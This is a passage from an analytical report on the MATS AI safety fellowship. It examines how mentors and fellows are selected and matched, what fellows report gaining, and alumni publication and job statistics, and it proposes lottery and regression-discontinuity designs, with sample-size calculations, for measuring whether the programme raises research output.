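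MATS generally accepted applicants with an average rating of at least 7. It also accepted some between 5 and 7 to keep a range of research directions, giving particular weight to specialists' ratings in neglected areas. Ratings from earlier fellows and MATS's research managers also influenced how many fellows returning mentors got. The table shows the result.

| Research track | Mentors who applied | Mentors accepted | Fellows |
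|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control of AI systems | 18 | 11 | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Agency (theories of how agents cooperate and learn values) | 15 | 6 | 10 |

MATS accepted 61% of the applicants in oversight and control but only 29% of those in interpretability. Six of the 12 advisers worked on interpretability, so a lack of specialists probably doesn't explain the low rate. Only one adviser worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what agents are, so that person's taste could strongly influence which applicants in that field were accepted.

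MATS describes the system as a "chain of trust", in which it chooses advisers, advisers choose mentors, and mentors choose fellows. This lets a small staff support research they can't judge themselves. But if the advisers share a mistaken view about which research is promising, the mentors will tend to share it, and so will the fellows they pick.

A critic objected that outsiders couldn't check the process without knowing who the advisers were. MATS replied that anonymity lets advisers be honest about prominent people, and later named all but two, who preferred to stay anonymous. Some advisers were also applying to be mentors, so MATS ignored their ratings of themselves.

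Four ratings are too imprecise to support a sharp cut-off at 7. If each adviser is typically wrong by 1.5 points, the average of four ratings will typically be wrong by about 0.75, so there is little reason to prefer someone with 7.2 to someone with 6.8. MATS therefore probably loses little quality when it picks people rated below 7 for the sake of variety.

The larger weakness is that advisers mostly know an applicant's research, but few have seen the applicant mentor anyone. The studies of star scientists suggest that good ideas matter a lot, so judging the research is a sensible start. But a mentor with excellent ideas and no time may help less than a slightly weaker researcher who is available. A programme can ask new applicants to name everyone they have supervised in the past three years, and speak privately to several of those people. The programme should choose which ones, because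 applicants will suggest the people happiest with them.

### What fellows say they gained

Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) surveyed the 60 fellows in MATS's summer 2023 programme, who worked with 15 mentors. The fellows rated their mentors 8.0 out of 10 on average, and 61% said that at least half of the programme's value came from their mentor. One fellow put the share at 90%, because the mentor had noticed slight misconceptions in the fellow's thinking. Another put it at 10%, saying the mentor had raised objections and ideas the fellow would not have thought of.

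Fellows who would otherwise have worked at an alignment organisation gave their mentor more of the credit. Rocket and colleagues suggest that these fellows already had contacts in the field, so they gained less from meeting everyone else. If so, newcomers need introductions most, and people who already know the field need a mentor with time to discuss details. However, these are fellows' impressions, and nobody can observe what they would have learned with a different mentor.

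MATS mentors varied in how closely they guided fellows. About a quarter of fellows had complete control over their research direction, another quarter were given a project or chose from a list, and the rest were somewhere in between. Around half said their mentor discussed only the broad outline of the work, while the others got help with details. An experienced researcher may do well with either kind of mentor, but someone doing a first project could lose weeks with a mentor who never looks at the code. MATS responded by adding a description of each mentor's style for applicants.

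Many mentors had only one or two hours a week to discuss research, and 55% of fellows who used MATS's coaches thought their mentor wouldn't give them more time if they asked. The coaches helped with planning, career decisions and problems with colleagues. Only 15% of these fellows said a mentor with enough time could have provided nearly all of that help. The fellows estimated that coaching gave them an average of 22 extra productive hours over eight weeks, but the median was only eight hours. A few people got most of the benefit, and ten fellows accounted for half of the coaching time.

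Fellows also had a reason to hide problems from their mentors. MATS bases its decisions about funded extensions partly on the mentor's endorsement, so a fellow who admits to being stuck may fear losing the extension. In 2023 the coaches therefore kept what they heard confidential. Rocket and colleagues later decided that strict confidentiality had a drawback, because the coaches couldn't help mentors manage the research. A programme can instead have a research manager who talks openly to the mentor about the project, and let fellows take everything else to someone who has no part in evaluations.

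By the end of the summer, the typical fellow knew four or five more professionals they would feel comfortable asking for advice. Fellows also named six more potential collaborators on average. These contacts may help people find jobs, but Rocket and colleagues didn't check how many led to joint research.

### Matching fellows and mentors

In the summer 2026 round, 108 people accepted an offer from MATS. According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, 40 of them (37%) went to the group of mentors they had ranked first, and 66 in all (61%) went to one of their top three. Another 24 went to a lower choice, and 18 to a group that wasn't on their list, often because they hadn't submitted one. MATS takes this as a sign that the system works, but the figures measure only how many people got the groups they wanted. Nobody has compared the research of fellows who got their first choice with that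 of fellows who got their fifth.

MATS now decides on offers using both applicants' rankings of mentors and mentors' rankings of applicants. A standard way to combine such rankings is deferred acceptance, which American hospitals use to recruit junior doctors. Each applicant first applies to their top choice. Each mentor provisionally keeps the applicants they rank highest, up to their number of places, and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. Mentors can drop someone they have kept if an applicant they rank higher applies later. The process ends when every applicant has either been kept by a mentor or run out of choices.

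When the matching ends, no mentor and applicant would both prefer each other to the partners they have. Applicants also can't do better by hiding their true preferences, so they don't need to guess which mentors are realistic. But the matches are only as good as the rankings, and an applicant who ranks mentors by fame may end up with the busiest one. Before applicants rank anyone, a programme should tell them how many hours a week each mentor offers, how many other people the mentor supervises, who chooses the project, and what the last few fellows went on to do.

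Another approach is to match people to projects. In one of the autumn 2026 streams at MATS, fellows hear pitches for various projects, can pitch their own, and then get a project and mentors that suit their interests. They can see how a mentor thinks before they commit. This also suits fellows who are good at research but new to the field, since they may not know from a list of names which question they would enjoy working on.

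Whichever method a programme uses, each fellow should have a second person to turn to, preferably someone who recently did similar work, like the postdocs who seemed to help the PhD students in Feldon's study. A former fellow who spends two hours a week with three new ones may help them as much as a little more of a famous mentor's time would, and is much easier to find.

To introduce fellows to each other, staff could put them into groups of about ten with related interests in the first week and have each fellow explain one problem they would like help with. The programme shouldn't require joint projects, because partners spend time coordinating, and two fellows who each have a good question may achieve more by criticising each other's plans than by merging them. Fellows who find a better fit in the first weeks should be able to change mentors, as a few did in 2023, without hurting their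 chances of an extension.

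## Checking whether a programme raised research output

A programme that picks promising people will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. So although many alumni of the best-known AI safety fellowships publish papers and find jobs in the field, this doesn't show that the fellowships helped them. No AI safety programme has published a comparison that separates the effect of selection from the effect of training. A programme as large as MATS could get a rough answer within about three years by filling some of its places at random.

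### Good alumni from a useless programme

Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a programme and 200 of them are strong. Over the next two years, 70% of the strong applicants and 20% of the others will publish a paper, whether or not they get in. The programme admits 100 people, 60 of them strong. Of those 60, 42 publish, and so do eight of the other 40, so half of the fellows publish. Among the 900 rejected applicants, 250 publish, or 28%. The fellows publish at nearly twice the rate of the rejected applicants only because a larger share of them were strong when they applied.

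If the same programme had chosen better and admitted 90 strong applicants, 65% of its fellows would have published. The figure would also have been 65% if it had admitted only 60 strong applicants but its training had raised every fellow's chance of publishing by 15 percentage points. A programme therefore can't tell good selection from good training using alumni records alone. It also needs an estimate of the counterfactual, which is what the same people would have done without the programme.

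### What programmes report

*Do AI Safety Talent Programmes Work?* reports that AI safety talent programmes have received at least $70 million. Of the 17 programmes it covers, those that mention a counterfactual at all rely on asking participants what they would have done without the programme.

MATS publishes more about its results than most programmes. In August 2026, it reported 631 alumni, more than 215 publications and more than 17,000 citations. It also reported that 75% of those who had finished before 2026 were working in AI safety or security, and that 10% of alumni had co-founded an AI safety start-up that was still active. Earlier in the year, it had reported 80% for those who finished before 2025. The newer figure may be lower because the 2025 alumni had less time to find work, or because jobs had become scarcer.

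The earlier announcement listed just over 200 publications and 12,300 citations. Within months, citations rose by more than a third, while the number of publications hardly changed. Old papers keep gaining citations whatever the programme does, so the total is a poor measure of recent cohorts' work.

A job-placement rate of 75 to 80% also seems normal for these fellowships. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined more than 600 profiles of people from nine programmes, including MATS, and found that around 80% were still working in AI safety. More than 10% had done another fellowship afterwards. When someone does two fellowships and then gets a job, both programmes can count the job as a success, even if neither was needed.

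### Publication rates by cohort

MATS also tracks which alumni have published. The table separates fellows who did only the main programme from those who stayed for an extension, which MATS numbers as its own cohort (6.1 is the extension of 6.0). Anyone who took part more than once appears under their latest cohort.

| Cohort | Published, main programme only | Published, with extension | Published, both groups together |
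|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 65% |
| Sixth | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 76% |
| Seventh | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 77% |
| Eighth | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 59% |
| Ninth | 12 of 87 (14%) | none yet | 14% |

MATS points out that fellows in its ninth cohort had had only about six months to publish, while those in the sixth had had about two years. The ninth cohort's lower paper count therefore doesn't mean the programme got worse. A fairer comparison would count the papers each cohort had published by the same point, such as two years after it started.

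In the sixth cohort, 94% of the extension group published, compared with 62% of those who left after the main programme. Both groups started together, so time since starting doesn't explain the gap. But the extension fellows had been selected twice. For the fifth cohort's extension, MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants, based on their mentors' endorsements, their research plans and whether they had secured funding. Those accepted then had four more months to work. Almost all of them said they had only begun to build momentum in the main programme's ten weeks and were far from having publishable results. The extension probably helps people finish papers, but by less than the gap between the two groups suggests.

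Some of the papers may also have been under way before the fellowship began. This matters most shortly after a programme ends, when few fellows have had time to start, finish and publish a new project. A programme can ask applicants to list their unfinished papers, then exclude those papers from its count.

### What alumni say in surveys

In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were working on alignment, including 29% who were working independently rather than for an employer. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on how many of the people who didn't reply were working on alignment. Of those who replied, 68% had published alignment research, but the most common kind of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong.

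A later survey shows how far voluntary replies can mislead. According to MATS, all six respondents who had done only the fifth cohort's main programme said they had published, but MATS's own records show a paper for 14 of the 26 people in that group. The two sources roughly agree for the sixth and seventh cohorts, so the bias isn't always large. The survey's job figures are less credible. It reports that, of 18 people from the eighth cohort's extension, 94% worked at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies, which is very unlikely.

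The 2024 survey asked about the counterfactual directly. If they hadn't taken part, 78% of respondents thought, their publication would "possibly" or "probably" not exist. "Possibly" covers a lot of uncertainty, and people who liked a programme may give it too much credit. Many would have done some research anyway. When MATS asked its summer 2023 fellows what they might have done instead, half mentioned independent research, 46% studying on their own and 41% a job at a technology company. (They could choose more than one answer.)

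Alumni can still describe how a programme helped them. In the later survey, 32 people mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. According to MATS's summary, alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials, but skills were the most common single answer. The difference between skills and credentials matters because a stronger CV can get someone a job that an equally good researcher would otherwise have had, which would raise the programme's placement rate without raising the field's research output.

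### Research plans and mentor ratings

A programme would learn faster if a measure taken during the fellowship reliably predicted later output. MATS fellows write a research plan that reviewers score, but the scores have correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings of the same fellows. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* gives correlations of 0.23 in the seventh cohort, 0.11 in the eighth and 0.06 in the ninth. The correlations between the scores and whether a fellow later published were 0.08, -0.03 and 0.04.

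The apparent decline from 0.23 to 0.06 could easily be chance, since each cohort had fewer than 100 fellows with both scores. The estimated correlation across all three cohorts is about 0.13. The ninth cohort had also had little time to publish. MATS suggests that the newer scoring rules, which include how much the work would reduce risks from AI, may measure something that mentors don't look for. A good plan can also fail for unforeseeable reasons.

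The weak correlation shows that the two measures often give different results, but not which one is wrong, so it doesn't justify MATS's conclusion that mentor evaluations are the better measure of how well a fellow did. MATS could test that conclusion by checking whether mentor evaluations predict the quality of fellows' work two years later. Writing a plan may still help fellows think, though one former fellow complained that the proposal and a short talk took quite a bit of time away from research.

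Mentor evaluations also have a problem, because the four ratings each mentor gives a fellow mostly move together. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average that captures the most variation in the ratings. In each of four cohorts, this average captured 60 to 69% of the variation, compared with the roughly 25% expected if the ratings were unrelated.

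MATS attributes the similarity between a mentor's ratings of a fellow to the mentor's general impression (a halo effect), but some fellows may also be good at everything. In either case, a programme should treat the ratings as one overall score, and four ratings from one mentor are much less informative than one rating from each of four people. But the differences between the ratings aren't all noise. A second pattern accounted for another 21 to 23% of the variation, and in the eighth cohort some ratings were more closely related to coding scores than others.

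Even accurate mentor ratings can't show whether a programme raised output, because rejected applicants don't have mentors to rate them. The ratings also have little room to rise. In summer 2023, mentors rated their enthusiasm for the fellow continuing in research at 7 out of 10 or higher for 94% of fellows.

### Comparing people on either side of the bar

A programme could compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, as the study of Dutch grants did. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design because they look for a jump in output at the admission cut-off.

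In a 2011 study, the economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren applied this design to postdoctoral training grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). These grants are a useful model because they support researchers early in their careers. Using data on every application from 1980 to 2000, including the unsuccessful ones, Jacob and Lefgren found that a grant led to about one additional publication over the next five years, a 20% increase. Ordinary regression, a simpler method, gave a similar answer in this case.

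*The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, a later study of people who applied between 1996 and 2008, found that the fellowships raised the chance of winning a later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points. Winning a later award is weaker evidence of better research than extra papers would be, because in the Dutch competition applicants who narrowly won got more funding later without publishing more.

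A fellowship would find the NIH method hard to copy. MATS has no single cutoff at the last stage, because each group of mentors ranks its own applicants. It could compare the last people to get an offer from each group with the next people on that group's list, but this would give only a few dozen pairs per cohort.

The method also needs more people than a lottery does. Because applicants above the bar have higher scores as well as a place, the analysis has to separate the effect of the place from the effect of the score. If applicants are spread evenly on both sides of the bar and output rises steadily with the score, the method needs about four times as many people as a lottery to give an equally precise answer.

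### How many people a lottery needs

A lottery among near-equal applicants assigns places by chance alone, so winners and losers will be alike on average, even in qualities nobody measured. A lottery of this kind showed that the CeMENT workshop for economists had benefits.

Suppose that 50% of borderline applicants would publish within two years without the programme, and 65% would with it. By the usual standards, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and only a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

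n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

p₁ is 0.50 and p₂ is 0.65, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% standards. This gives 7.84 × 0.4775 / 0.0225 = 166, and a slightly more exact formula gives about 170.

If a programme filled 60 of its 120 places by lottery from 120 borderline applicants, each cohort would add 60 winners and 60 losers to the study. It would need three cohorts to reach 170 in each group. With three fellowships a year, MATS could enrol enough people in one year and have an answer two years after the last cohort. A single cohort would have only about a 40% chance of detecting the effect, and its estimate could be off by 17 percentage points in either direction.

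If the programme were willing to allocate only 30 places per cohort by lottery, from 60 applicants, it would need six cohorts. Drawing from 120 applicants instead would reduce this to four, because the additional applicants who lose the lottery make the comparison more precise and take little effort to follow. But applicants in a larger pool are likely to be less equally matched.

The lottery measures the effect on borderline applicants, which may differ from the effect on the strongest ones. Borderline applicants are the right people to study for a programme deciding whether to expand, since it would be adding them.

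### What could blur the comparison

Losers may get similar training elsewhere. MATS encourages rejected applicants to reapply, and says it often accepts people who have applied many times. If 30% of the losers got into the same programme later or into an equally good one, and 10% of the winners turned down their place, the difference between the groups would shrink from 15 percentage points to 9. The study would then need about 465 people in each group, or eight cohorts.

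Leaving out the people who lost the draw but found another place would make the comparison worse, because they are probably among the most able or determined. The analysis should keep everyone in the group the draw put them in. The two groups differ by 0.6 in the share who got the training, so dividing the 9-point difference by 0.6 gives the 15-point effect on those whose training depended on the draw. The 9-point difference is also useful because it measures the effect of winning a place when other programmes exist.

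Losing the draw could also discourage people. Narrowly missing an NIH grant made some scientists leave the NIH system. If the same happened here, part of the gap in output between winners and losers would come from the harm of rejection rather than the benefit of training. Telling the losers that they lost only by chance might reduce this harm.

Whether someone has published at all is also a crude measure. A member of MATS staff thought it plausible that one to five people account for most of a cohort's impact, but this measure gives them no more weight than anyone else who has published. AI tools could also make papers so easy to produce that nearly everyone in both groups has one. Comparing total output would capture the contribution of those few people, but because output is so unequal, the study would need more participants. If the logarithm of output has a standard deviation of 1, detecting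 a 20% rise like the one in the NIH study would take about 470 people per group.

Outside experts could instead rate each person's best work without knowing who won the draw. With 180 people in each group, this would usually detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. People who produced nothing should get the lowest rating, since leaving them out would hide any effect the programme had on whether people stay in research.

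### Waiting lists and rejected applicants

If organisers don't want to reject people at random, they can accept everyone in the pool and randomly choose who starts now and who starts in the next cohort. Those waiting serve as the comparison group. With three cohorts a year, the wait is only about four months, which is long enough to test whether fellows have become better at designing experiments but too short to measure an effect on papers.

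A programme can also use its ordinary waiting list as a lottery. If several people on the list would suit the same mentor equally well, it can draw their order at random and later compare the research output of those who got a place with that of those who didn't. Few people per cohort would be involved, so collecting enough data would take years.

The easiest design is to compare accepted applicants with rejected ones, which requires no change to the selection process. *Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program* did this for a Harvard programme for medical researchers, and found usable publication data for 361 of 378 rejected applicants. The rejected applicants averaged 2.77 papers a year, compared with 2.94 for those accepted. The difference could easily be chance, but the data can't rule out a gain of 20%. Among those who had stayed in this kind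 of research, 72% of the accepted group later won NIH funding, compared with 58% of the rejected group.

Comparing fellows with rejected applicants usually overstates a programme's effect, because the fellows were probably stronger to begin with. An AI safety programme can reduce this bias by comparing fellows only with rejected finalists who had similar scores, earlier papers and experience. But if mentors turned someone down because of a bad interview and nobody recorded it, the programme can't adjust for it. The comparison is still much better than none, and MATS could start with the applicants it has already rejected.

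### What to keep from the start

Most of these comparisons become impossible if a programme deletes its rejected applications or records only who got in. It should tell applicants about the follow-up when they apply, ask for their consent, and keep:

- every applicant's scores from every stage, with the scoring rules used that year
- each mentor's full ranking, and who was offered a place, declined it or joined from the waiting list
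- the pool and result of any random draw
- the papers and projects each applicant had finished or under way when they applied
- what each applicant planned to do if rejected, recorded before the decision
- a lasting way to find each person's work, such as a researcher ID and a personal email address
- any other fellowships that accepted or rejected applicants attended later
- everyone's papers, code and jobs one, two and three years after the programme's start date, found by the same search for fellows and rejected applicants
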